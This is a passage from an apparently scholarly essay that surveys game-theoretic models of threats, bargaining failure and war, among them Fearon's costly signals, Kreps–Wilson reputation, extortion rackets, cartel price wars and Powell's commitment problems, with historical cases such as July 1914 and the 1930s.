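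Fearon proves that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and that the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. His proof covers only equilibria in which A doesn't choose among demands at random. He conjectures that the result holds more widely, and reports finding no counterexample. But costless talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining. Fearon cites work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a trader can use it to show he is willing to negotiate seriously.

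B can try to make its announcement more convincing by taking on a burden. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and ensuring that leaders will suffer politically at home if they back down. But the burden has to be one that a less resolved B would be unwilling to bear.

Wasting money doesn't meet this condition in the $100 example. Suppose A would reduce its demand from $60 to $50 if B signaled by wasting money. If war costs B $35, B would have accepted the larger demand and kept $40, so it gains $10 from the reduction. If war costs B only $5, B would have fought and averaged $45, so it gains $5. A B less willing to fight would therefore pay more for the signal.

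A risk of war can separate the B with a cost of $5 from the B with a cost of $35. Suppose sending the signal brings a 30% chance of war. The B with a cost of $5 then averages $48.50 by sending it, which is better than $45. The B with a cost of $35 averages $39.50, which is worse than the $40 it can get by staying quiet. But a B with a cost of $20, which would have accepted A's original demand peacefully and kept $40, can now average $44 by sending the signal. These figures cover only B's incentives, since A might respond differently once it knew who was sending the signal. Still, they show why Fearon concludes that costly signals can raise the overall risk of war as well as lower it.

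Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, is more hopeful about signals that involve preparing to fight. He argues that military threats can convince an opponent of a state's intentions and can make war less likely than other means of coercion would. But they are expensive, particularly when the aim is to coerce rather than fight. Leaders may decide that settling the matter by force would be easier than mobilizing on the scale needed to persuade a determined opponent, so the expense of making a threat believable can become a reason for war.

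### July 1914

Fearon applies this reasoning to the weeks before the First World War. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and they needed to know whether Russia and Britain would fight. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

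Britain's position was just as hard to judge. On 26 July, Germany's ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that Britain and France might think Germany was bluffing and promise Russia support to avoid alienating it.

Bethmann Hollweg also had reason to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria. Revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, which might cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, didn't see the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July. By then, diplomatic and military moves had made it harder for both Austria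 and Germany to back down. European leaders also believed that striking first brought a large advantage, and Fearon thinks this meant that relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

The case shows how a true warning can fail to persuade, but it doesn't show that private information alone caused the war. Fearon acknowledges that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power made its leaders more willing to take risks, and he notes that an important school of historians believes Germany wanted the war. If they are right, even a warning that Germany believed might have made little difference.

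### Whether a different procedure would keep the peace

A take-it-or-leave-it demand is a crude way to negotiate, and a mediator or a longer exchange of offers might avoid conflict more often. There are too many possible procedures to examine one at a time, so economists use the revelation principle. It states that whatever procedure the parties use, the same equilibrium outcome can be reached by a simpler one in which each party reports its private information and does best by reporting it honestly. So if none of these simpler procedures always avoids conflict, no procedure does.

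In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published the best-known result in this area, which concerns a sale. The buyer and seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit them both. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee this if both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money.

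Suppose the seller's and buyer's values both lie between 0 and 100. A fixed price of 50 gives neither party a reason to lie, but it prevents a sale between a seller who values the item at 10 and a buyer who values it at 40. They could trade if the price depended on the values they reported, but then the seller would have a reason to overstate their value and the buyer to understate theirs, and some worthwhile sales would fail.

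Fey and Ramsay point out that two sides facing a costly war both know that some settlement would be better than fighting, whereas a buyer and a seller may have nothing to gain from trading. Fey and Ramsay ask when a procedure can guarantee a settlement, given that either side can reject any agreement and fight.

If the only private information is each side's cost of fighting, some procedure can always prevent war. An arbitrator could propose a split that matches each side's chance of winning. If the odds are even and the stake is $100, each side gets $50. War would be worth $50 minus its costs to either side, so neither has a reason to fight, however small its costs are.

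But a peaceful procedure of this kind must give B the same expected terms whether war would cost it $5 or $35. Otherwise, a B with worse terms would imitate one with better terms, which is safe when nobody ever fights. Fey and Ramsay show that if costs can be as low as zero, each side must on average get exactly what its chance of winning would give it. A side can therefore gain from its opponent's fear of war only if there is some risk of war.

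The same logic applies to the coercer whose targets might lose anything from 0 to 100. If it demands nothing, it never has to punish anyone, but it also gains nothing from its threat. To gain anything, it has to make a demand that some targets will refuse.

### When strength is private

Private information about military strength is a harder problem, because what one side knows about its own army affects what war is worth to the other. Jackson and Morelli's *The Reasons for Wars* (2009) gives the example of a country, B, that is equally likely to be strong or weak. B wins a war against country A with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak, and A can't tell which it is.

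Suppose the stake is $100 and war costs each side $5. A strong B expects $70 from war, so any procedure that always keeps the peace must give it at least that much. A weak B can pretend to be strong, so it must get at least $70 too. That leaves A with at most $30. But A wins half the time on average and expects $45 from war, so it would rather fight. No procedure can always keep the peace, because the two sides together would need $115 and there is only $100 to divide. An outsider that cared enough about peace could contribute the missing $15.

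Fey and Ramsay give the general condition under which a procedure can guarantee peace. It depends on how much the strongest possible version of each side would expect to win in a war, before counting costs. If these two amounts add up to more than the stake plus the combined costs of war, no procedure can guarantee peace. Otherwise, at least one can. In the example, a strong B expects $75 and A expects $50, which is $25 more than the stake, so a procedure can guarantee peace only if war costs the two sides at least $25 between them.

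These results assume that neither side can prove its strength and that either can back out at any stage. They may not apply to agents that can verify each other's claims and make binding commitments, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model.

Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example of private strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how their own army had improved. They couldn't convince the Russians by simply announcing that their army was good, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

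Fearon is cautious about how common such cases are. If private information about strength often mattered, a rational leader who met a firm opponent would sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected and his own side less likely to win. Fearon didn't know of a clear example of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may have more to do with the limits of human reasoning than with secret information. If so, better reasoners would disagree about strength less often, but they could still be unsure how willing their opponents were to fight.

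### Who chooses the procedure

Even when a peaceful procedure exists, the coercer may prefer one that risks war. Suppose that war costs each side $20 in Jackson and Morelli's example. A fixed split of $60 for B and $40 for A would keep the peace, since a strong B expects $55 from war and A expects $30. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it could safely ask for $45 and leave B with $55. But A does better by demanding almost $95. A weak B accepts, because war is worth only $5 to it, and a strong B fights. A averages about $50, and half of its threats end in war.

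Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, prove that when only B has private information, A can do no better through more flexible negotiation than by making its best take-it-or-leave-it demand. If two versions of B were both certain to settle but on different terms, the one with the worse terms would imitate the other. A therefore can't use negotiation to reserve better terms for stronger versions of B.

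Further offers don't help either if the parties lose by waiting. If B is going to fight eventually, it does better to fight immediately. Once everyone who would fight has done so, those who remain have no reason to put off a settlement. Fey and Kenkel show that in a broad group of games with alternating offers, weaker opponents accept the first offer, stronger ones fight, and bargaining ends there.

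The result assumes that bargaining doesn't change what war would be worth to either side. This excludes surprise attacks. It also excludes mobilizations that shift the balance of power, which Slantchev considers central to military threats. Fey and Kenkel found that real crises in which a state issued an ultimatum were not significantly more likely than others to end in war. This fits their theory, which predicts that the bargaining procedure is unrelated to the risk of war when states choose the procedure that suits them best. But the support is weak, because states may issue ultimatums mainly when they expect the other side to give in.

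## The case that harm is carried out to keep later threats believable

In the running example, a coercer that has not bound itself to punish does not punish a target that refuses, because inflicting the harm would cost it 20. But suppose nine other targets are watching, and each would pay 50 if it expected to suffer for refusing. Harming the first target still costs 20, but it might now bring in 450. On this view, rational coercers carry out some threats because doing so makes their later threats believable.

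This raises two difficulties. The other targets already know that the coercer loses by punishing, so it isn't obvious what they would learn from seeing it punish someone. And if a reputation for punishing makes targets give in, the first target should give in too, which leaves the coercer with nobody to punish.

### Selten's chain store

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), the economist Reinhard Selten showed how little other targets might learn from seeing a threat carried out. A chain store has a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns, say, 2 and the rival earns nothing. If the rival enters and the store shares the market, the rival earns 0.5 and the store earns nothing. If the store starts a price war instead, the rival loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

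In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten, so it shares the market, and the rival enters. Nothing the store does in the second-to-last town can change this, so a price war there would also waste money. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters and the store never fights. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) points out that even a rival that had watched the store fight everyone before it would still expect the store to share the market. Selten found this conclusion so implausible that he thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people behave.

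### A one-in-ten chance that the store is tough

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept the players rational but made the rivals slightly unsure of the store's motives. The store may be ordinary, with the payoffs above, or it may be tough. A tough store gains from a price war in the short run and always fights. Suppose the rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the store is tough, and each can see what happened in earlier towns.

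A rival that enters loses 0.5 if there is a price war and gains 0.5 if there isn't, so it enters if the chance of a price war is below one half. That chance depends on how many towns are left, including the rival's own. The table shows the chance that the first rival to enter faces a price war.

| Towns left | Chance that the store fights | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | Stay out |
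| 4 | 80% | Stay out |
| 3 | 40% | Enter |
| 2 | 20% | Enter |
| 1 | 10% | Enter |

With five or more towns left, even an ordinary store would fight. If it gave in, later rivals would know it was ordinary and would all enter. Rivals therefore stay out until three towns are left. At that point, an ordinary store has less to protect and fights only one time in three. The rival faces a 40% chance of a price war, with 10% coming from tough stores and 30% from ordinary ones.

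The ordinary store has to be unpredictable at this stage. If it never fought, a price war would prove that the store was tough and keep the last two rivals out, so an ordinary store would do better to fight. If it always fought, the next rival would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. When an ordinary store fights one time in three, a price war raises the next rival's estimate that the store is tough from 10% to 25%. That rival would then break even on average by entering, and it stays out half the time, which is just enough to repay the store for the fight.

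Following the same rules to the last town gives an average of about 0.6 price wars for the whole series, however many towns there are. With 20 towns, the store carries out about 3% of its threats, and only in the last three towns. Tough stores account for about two-fifths of these price wars. Reputation makes the threat believable in this model, but the store rarely has to carry it out.

A much smaller doubt is enough if the series is long. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough, rivals stay out while at least ten towns remain. But the store has to care enough about future profit. In the example, an ordinary store gives in to the first rival that enters if it values next period's profit less than a third as much as this period's.

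Highly rational agents might know each other's motives too well to have such doubts. But Kreps and Wilson report a suggestion from Paul Milgrom that the store's reputation can survive even if every rival knows that the store is ordinary, as long as the rivals aren't sure the others know. The store may then fight to impress rivals that might still be uncertain, and a rival that expects this stays out. Selten's argument requires the store's motives to be common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson consider a very strong assumption in real life.

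In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals have a different doubt. The store always loses by fighting in any single market, but rivals think it might be following a simple rule, such as fighting everyone. As this doubt shrinks toward zero, a price war can still have a real chance of deterring the next rival, but the chance that a price war happens at all falls to zero.

### Rivals that enter despite the warning

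Price wars can be common only if some rivals enter even though they expect a fight. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and some may have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if a price war were certain. The store has to fight these rivals to discourage others. If one rival in 20 were like this, a store with 100 towns would fight about five price wars, most of them long before the last town.

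Private information and reputation together lead the store to carry out its threat. It can't tell in advance which rivals will enter despite the threat, and it punishes those that do because other rivals are watching.

Milgrom and Roberts mention real cases that might fit this explanation. Government inquiries early in the twentieth century found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars broke out with Maxwell House, which may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter the New York City market. But Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the shipping companies cut prices to deter later entrants.

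Price wars can also last long when the rival has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single rival faces the store repeatedly, and the store suspects that the rival might gain from entering even during a price war. A rival that would not gain can exploit this suspicion by refusing to leave. Each side keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first.

Suppose the contest can last up to ten years and the payoffs above are yearly. The rival thinks there is a 1% chance that the store is tough, and the store thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is tough. In a version of the model where either side can give in at any moment, an ordinary player must find holding out a little longer exactly as good as giving in, which determines how quickly each side gives in. At the start, the store gives in at a rate of 10% a year and the rival at 5%. About 35% of these price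 wars would last more than five years.

In the model where only the store's motives are in doubt, the store almost never carries out its threat, but when the other side's motives are also in doubt, both sides may suffer for years even though neither has made a mistake.

### Gangs that may not be armed

Extortion gangs also make the same threat to many targets. Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, ask how a gang could make its threats credible by investing in the means of violence beforehand. Potential victims can't be sure whether it has made this investment. If there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion, but if there are many, every subgame-perfect equilibrium involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

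Suppose, as a simplified example, that a gang demands 10 from each of 101 shops. Once it has spent 200 to arm itself, burning down a shop that refuses costs it nothing more. A fire costs the shop's owner 60. The gang visits the shops in turn, and the other owners pay unless the first one refuses and goes unpunished.

If owners were certain that the gang was unarmed, they would all refuse to pay. But the gang could then arm itself, burn the first shop and collect 1,000 from the other 100. With only 20 shops, it would collect 190, which is less than the 200 that the weapons cost. If owners were certain that the gang was armed, they would all pay, so the gang could save the 200 by not arming itself.

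With 101 shops, the gang must therefore arm itself some of the time, and the first owner must refuse some of the time. Their incentives balance when the gang has a one-in-six chance of being armed and the owner has a one-in-five chance of refusing, so a shop burns in one of every 30 such encounters. With more shops, the chance would be lower but never zero.

The violence in this example depends on the gang's investment in weapons being hidden from the owners. If the gang could show them its weapons, they would all pay and the gang would not burn anything.

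In *Extortion* (1998), the same economists add the police in a later model and show that gangs can destroy property in equilibrium. According to *The Extortion Relationship* (2016), a simulation study that reviews this literature, the chance of punishment in their model depends on how much effort the gangs and the police each choose to make. This contest makes punishment uncertain, and shop owners compare the cost of paying with the risk of resisting.

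The economists Konrad and Skaperdas find that gangs may respond to increased police protection by becoming more active. Gangs that plan ahead often, but not always, waste fewer resources than short-sighted ones. The economists also count long-run damage to production among the main harms of extortion, so even a racket that rarely burns a shop can do serious harm.

### Impostors who borrow the Mafia's name

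A gang with an established reputation also has to deal with other criminals using its name. Smith and Varese (2001), in *Payment, Protection and Punishment*, model a racket in which impostors pose as Mafiosi and demand money. Owners sometimes refuse to pay to filter out the impostors, but this means they sometimes refuse real Mafiosi, who punish them to protect the Mafia's reputation.

Suppose again that the demand is 10 and the harm would be 60. Real Mafiosi always punish a refusal and impostors never do. An owner should pay if at least one demand in six is real. If owners always paid, more impostors would appear until fewer than one demand in six was real, and owners would stop paying.

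Suppose also that each impostor's risk of being caught is equivalent to a loss of 6. Posing as a Mafioso stops being worthwhile if owners refuse 40% of demands. In equilibrium, one demand in six is real and owners refuse 40% of demands. The real Mafia then punishes 40% of the owners it approaches, but only about 7% of all demands end in violence.

Impostors cause all the violence in this example, even though they never hurt anyone. If real Mafiosi could prove who they were, owners would pay them and ignore everyone else.

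*The Extortion Relationship* explains that Smith and Varese's Mafiosi punish only when few police are around. If police are usually present in strength, owners never pay and impostors make no demands, but the Mafia still occasionally punishes someone when the police are absent. If police are scarce, owners who think most demands are real pay everyone, including the impostors. Owners test demands when neither condition clearly holds.

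Smith and Varese argue that violence keeps recurring because punishing owners restores the Mafia's reputation, which attracts impostors again and leads owners to resume testing demands. Changes in policing, Mafia leadership disputes and even inflation can also set off violence until people's beliefs adjust. Violence is therefore a sign that the Mafia's control is incomplete. Where there are few police and the Mafia has eliminated the impostors, owners pay and the violence stops.

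*The Extortion Relationship* simulates a similar racket with 1,000 owners who gradually forget. After being punished, an owner puts the probability of punishment for another refusal at 1, then divides it by 1.1 at each step without punishment. The demand is 100 and the possible damage is 1,000,000, so the owner pays until the probability falls below one in 10,000. After 97 steps, or a little over three months in the simulation, the owner refuses again.

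Forgetting causes these repeated refusals, and an ideal reasoner wouldn't forget in this way. The simulation also found that the racket needs far less punishment to keep owners paying when they also learn from their neighbours' experiences, which may apply more widely. The number of punishments therefore depends partly on how many targets learn from each one.

### Threats combined with payments

In the chain-store game, a reputation too weak to keep a rival out is worth nothing, but a coercer who demands money can profit from a weaker reputation by asking for less. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, use this idea to extend Kreps and Wilson's model. In their version, a coercer faces a series of targets and can combine a threat with a payment in either direction, for example by bribing an official who fears retaliation or demanding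 money from a shopkeeper.

In the running example, the target loses 60 and the coercer loses 20 if the harm is carried out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the coercer is tough and punishes every refusal, and that one target in ten refuses every demand. While at least four targets remain, even an ordinary coercer punishes every refusal, so it can demand the full 60. If nobody refuses, it can still get about 29, 8 and 3 from the last three targets.

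A coercer with only two targets would get about 8 from the first and 3 from the second. Without a second target, it could ask the first for only 3. Dal Bó and colleagues show that reputation has value in their model whenever there are at least two targets, however small the doubt.

The coercer harms only the targets that refuse every demand, because the others always accept. In a long series, it therefore harms about 10% of its targets. If every target were willing to bargain, it would harm none. The model doesn't explain why some targets always refuse.

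Dal Bó and colleagues apply their result to a legal dispute about Thomas Maloney, a corrupt judge in Cook County, Illinois. In 1990, the legal scholar Ian Ayres accused him in open court of extortion. A jury had convicted two men of murder, and Maloney had sentenced them to death. They later sought a new trial. They hadn't bribed him, and they argued that taking bribes in other cases had given him a reason to be biased against defendants who didn't pay.

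Judge Richard Posner wasn't persuaded, writing that an incentive to favour the prosecution didn't mean Maloney had favoured it more than he otherwise would have. He also noted that Maloney had presided over about 6,000 cases, so a rule of automatic reversal could undo many judgments. Ayres replied that incentives do affect behaviour, and that harsh sentences for those who didn't pay would help a corrupt judge extract money from later defendants.

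The model supports Ayres's claim about the incentive. A judge who loses something by imposing unfair sentences can still gain from a reputation for imposing them, even if he won't hear many more cases. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that courts should review the past trials of judges found to have taken bribes. But the model can't show whether Maloney gave any particular defendant a harsher sentence for this reason.

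### When fighting uses up the means to fight

Punishing one challenger may deter the next, but it can leave the coercer too weak to punish again. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) shows that in such cases, giving in to the first challenger can deter the second better. Treisman uses "appeasement" to mean making one-sided concessions in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict.

Suppose an empire demands 15 from each of two provinces, and fighting costs each side 10. A strong empire can collect the 15 by force, while a weak one fights and gets nothing. The provinces think there is a 70% chance that the empire is strong.

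If fighting doesn't reduce the empire's strength, even a weak empire would fight the first province to rebel. It would lose 10, but the second province would still think it was probably strong and pay 15. The first province can foresee this, so it pays as well.

Now suppose that one war halves what a strong empire can collect in the next. After fighting the first province, it could get only 7.5 from the second at a cost of 10, so it wouldn't fight again. The second province would therefore rebel. The empire would collect 15 from the first province, pay 10 for the war and end up with 5.

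If the empire lets the first province go, it keeps its full strength. The second province then faces a 70% chance of losing 25 if it rebels, which is worse than paying 15, so it pays. A strong empire therefore does better by appeasing the first province, and a weak one can safely do the same. Since both kinds of empire would give in, the second province can't tell from this whether the empire is strong or weak.

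In Treisman's model, this strategy works only if the second challenger initially thinks the empire is more likely to be strong than weak, and the stakes are neither too low nor too high. Even then, the first challenger gets what it wants. But fear for its reputation doesn't always give a rational state a reason to fight.

Treisman cites Pericles, who urged the Athenians to abandon their land to the Spartans rather than fight for it, because their colonies would revolt if Athens lost too many troops. Treisman also argues that selective concessions seem to have slowed the decline of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its decline by trying to defend its reputation whatever the consequences.

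What others learn from a concession depends on the circumstances. Treisman argues that if the United States gave in to a nuclear-armed North Korea, this wouldn't show that it lacked the resolve to fight a country without nuclear weapons. He finds more merit in Margaret Thatcher's claim that failing to defend the Falklands might invite challenges in places such as Gibraltar, because the stakes there were similar. He also notes that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that others judge states irresolute for backing down. If reputations depend this much on context, a state has fewer occasions to fight for them.

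### A price war that starts when nobody has cheated

In all of these models, the coercer knows whether the target has refused. A coercer that has to infer this from unreliable evidence may punish a target that complied. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the best-known model of this problem, which examines how a cartel can deter its members from cheating when demand is uncertain.

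The members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so when the price drops, they can't tell whether a member secretly produced more or customers bought less. They therefore agree that if the price falls below a certain level, they will all produce more for a fixed period, which hurts every member, and then go back to cooperating.

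In equilibrium, the threat of a price war stops everyone from cheating. The members know this, so when the price drops they can infer that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because cheating would become safe if they excused every low price on the grounds that nobody had a reason to cheat.

Suppose each period of cooperation has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each alarm leads to ten periods of punishment. The members cooperate for an average of 20 periods before an alarm, so they spend about a third of all periods punishing each other, even though nobody ever cheats.

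A price war may have to be long to deter cheating. Suppose each cartel member earns 10 per period while the members cooperate and 4 during a price war, for an average of 8 over time. A member can earn 14 by cheating for one period, but this raises the chance of an alarm that triggers a ten-period price war from 5% to 15%. The war would cost it 40 compared with its usual average, so the 10-percentage-point increase in risk is just enough to cancel out the gain of 4 from cheating. If the members don't discount the future, nine periods would be too few.

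Better detection makes shorter punishments possible. If cheating set off the alarm half the time instead of 15% of the time, two periods of punishment would be enough. The members would then spend only about 9% of their time in price wars, even with as many false alarms as before. Better reasoning alone wouldn't help, since the members already draw the right conclusion about who is innocent.

### Retaliating against the wrong attacker

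A deterrer may also know that an attack happened without knowing who did it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who receives an unreliable signal of which one attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

Suppose two states, X and Y, attack equally often, and the evidence points to the actual attacker 80% of the time. If the defender retaliates whenever it is at least 75% sure who attacked, it responds to every attack, and one retaliation in five hits an innocent state.

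If X begins to attack four times as often as Y, then even when the evidence points to Y, X is just as likely to be responsible. The defender therefore no longer retaliates against Y, which leaves Y freer to attack. Baliga and colleagues find in their model that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and become more aggressive too. Their article for a wider audience, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warns that if the United States concentrated on China and Russia and hit back hard after every cyberattack, it could tempt other adversaries to attack and could strike the wrong party.

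Better evidence strengthens deterrence if it reduces false alarms, or if the defender detects nothing in cases where it would otherwise have blamed the wrong party. But Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or if it tries to be too certain before it acts. In the example, suppose further investigation made the defender 98% sure in half of all cases and only 62% sure in the rest. It would make fewer mistakes, but it would retaliate only half as often, so attacking would become less risky.

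The defender can do better by committing in advance to a retaliation plan, even for cases where it would later prefer to hold back. But the best plan doesn't always involve more retaliation after every signal. The threat of retaliation deters a state only if attacking makes retaliation more likely, and a state that expects to be blamed for other states' attacks has less to gain by refraining from its own.

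## The case that conflict comes from too little commitment or too much

Hidden costs, doubts about a coercer's motives and unreliable evidence are all problems of incomplete information. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Powell finds that two sides who knew everything about each other might still fight if neither could rely on the other's promises about the future. Other theorists warn that too much commitment is also dangerous, because agents with a strong power to bind themselves may commit to incompatible demands and then be unable to back down.

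### A strong side that expects to weaken

Suppose A and B divide 100 in each of two periods, and either can start a war in either period. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything that remains to be divided. A would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. Both sides know all of this.

If A fights now, it has an 80% chance of winning 200, which is worth 160, or 150 after the cost of the war. B expects 30. Since the war would waste 20, both would prefer a settlement that gave A 160 and B 40. For example, A could take all 100 now and another 60 in the second period.

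But B won't hand over the 60 when the time comes. By then B will have a 70% chance of winning the last 100, so war will be worth 60 to it and it will leave A no more than 40. B would gladly promise more, but A couldn't hold it to the promise. If A keeps the peace, it therefore gets at most 100 now and 40 later. That is 10 less than A expects from fighting, so it attacks at once.

Under Powell's general condition for wars like this, the sides fight if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. That surplus is the total at stake minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting now. In the example, B can secure 30 now and 60 later, an increase of 30, while the surplus is 20. If A's later chance of winning were 0.5 instead of 0.3, B's increase would be only 10 and A would do better to wait.

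The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose two very patient sides divide an endless series of stakes, war would destroy a share d of the stakes' total value, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ. Powell's condition is then Δ(1 - d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, a jump of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A sudden 30-point rise meets the condition, but two separate 15-point rises do not. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested such a game in the laboratory and found fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself.

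### Surprise attacks and mountain passes

Powell argues that the same mechanism explains wars caused by the advantage of striking first. In Fearon's $100 example, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each side $20. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning to 75%. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to the war they are about to fight. But a side that keeps talking risks being attacked first, which would cut its chance of winning to 25%. Waiting therefore shifts power to the opponent, as the opponent's economic growth would.

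Countries also bargain over things that make their owner stronger, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed in a later model that a country will make small concessions of this kind, even though they lead to further demands, if each piece of land changes the balance of power only slightly. The dissatisfied side takes a little at a time, and there is no war because each demand leaves the other side no worse off than if it fought.

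Bargaining can fail over a river or a mountain pass, where gaining one more piece of land sharply changes a side's chance of winning a war. In Fearon's model, any such jump can cause a war between patient sides. Powell attributes this partly to an assumption that makes the cost of war negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, the risk of war depends largely on which side makes the offers. If the side that would lose the pass makes them, it keeps the benefits that war would have destroyed, so it can tolerate some loss of power. War is then certain only if the jump exceeds d/(1 - d), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the benefits. If the other side makes the offers, even a small jump can lead to war.

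Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem too, because a lottery can replace a war only if the loser has to accept the result. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if it is binding.

### Rulers who need a victory, and deterrence that costs too much

Sometimes the unreliable promise is between factions within a country. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake. War is worth $40 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each between $40 and $60 to fighting.

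In one state, whichever faction holds power keeps 90% of the state's gains and gives its rivals 10%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. It therefore expects half of whatever a settlement brings, but 82% of the $80 left after a victory. War is worth about $33 to this faction, so it would reject any settlement that gave its country less than about $66. The other state won't concede more than $60, so the two states fight. The rival faction would gain by promising the rulers a larger share in return for peace, but nobody could enforce this promise once the rivals took power.

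Even successful deterrence can lead to war if it is too expensive. Suppose two patient states spend 30% of their combined income on weapons every year, and a war would permanently destroy 25% of that income. At least one of them would prefer to fight, because the winner could stop arming. Both would do better to disarm, but neither can be sure that the other won't rearm.

Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the most favourable moment.

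### Wars between sides that know each other

Powell turned to commitment partly because private information explains some wars badly. According to figures he takes from Fearon, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination, so ignorance poorly explains why the two sides keep fighting.

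Britain's behaviour in the 1930s is another difficulty for models in which only private information causes war. In these models, a state that learns exactly what its rival wants will always concede it, because conceding leaves it better off than fighting. But the more Britain learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him.

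Germany's side is less clear. On 25 August 1939, Hitler called off his attack on Poland a few hours after ordering it, because he had learned that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. He may not yet have been willing to fight Britain. Powell acknowledges that the evidence before the summer of 1940 also fits an explanation based on private information. He thinks better information might have delayed the war but would not have prevented it, since Hitler attacked Britain in 1940 when he knew it was standing firm. Even if Powell is right, that doesn't show that an enforceable promise would have kept the peace, because Hitler may have wanted more than Britain would have conceded under any treaty.

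### A coercer who cannot promise to stop

A target that gives in to a threat also relies on a promise that it will be spared if it complies. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will keep him safe.

In the running example, the harm would cost the target 60, and the coercer has bound itself to punish a refusal. If the target thinks there is a chance r that it will suffer the harm even if it pays, it will pay at most 60(1 - r). When r is one half, that is 30, so the target will refuse a demand of 40 and the coercer will punish it, even though the target fully believed the threat. Punishment for refusing was already certain, so a stronger commitment to punish wouldn't help. The coercer needs a way to bind itself not to punish a target that pays.

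A coercer may also make another demand after being paid. A target that would pay 50 to avoid losing 60 will refuse if it expects another demand for 50 next month. But the prospect of future payments can protect the target. In Shavell and Spier's model, a coercer who would gain from doing the harm but can do it only once may hold off in order to keep collecting payments.

Suppose the coercer would gain 10 from the harm, the target would lose 60, and both sides value next month's money at 90% of this month's. If the target pays 2 every month, the future payments are always worth 18 to the coercer, so it holds off. The payments cost the target 20 in present value, much less than the 60 it would lose. Both sides have to treat a missed payment as the end of the arrangement, or the target could skip payments safely.

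If both sides know when the payments will end, the arrangement collapses, because nothing restrains the coercer after the last payment. Both sides would be better off if the target could pay 30 once in return for a binding promise, because the coercer would give up a gain of only 10 and the target would avoid a loss of 60.

Complying can also make a target more vulnerable. A state that gives up its weapons under threat is easier to threaten again. By Powell's condition, it may do better to fight while it still has them.

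### Commitments that collide

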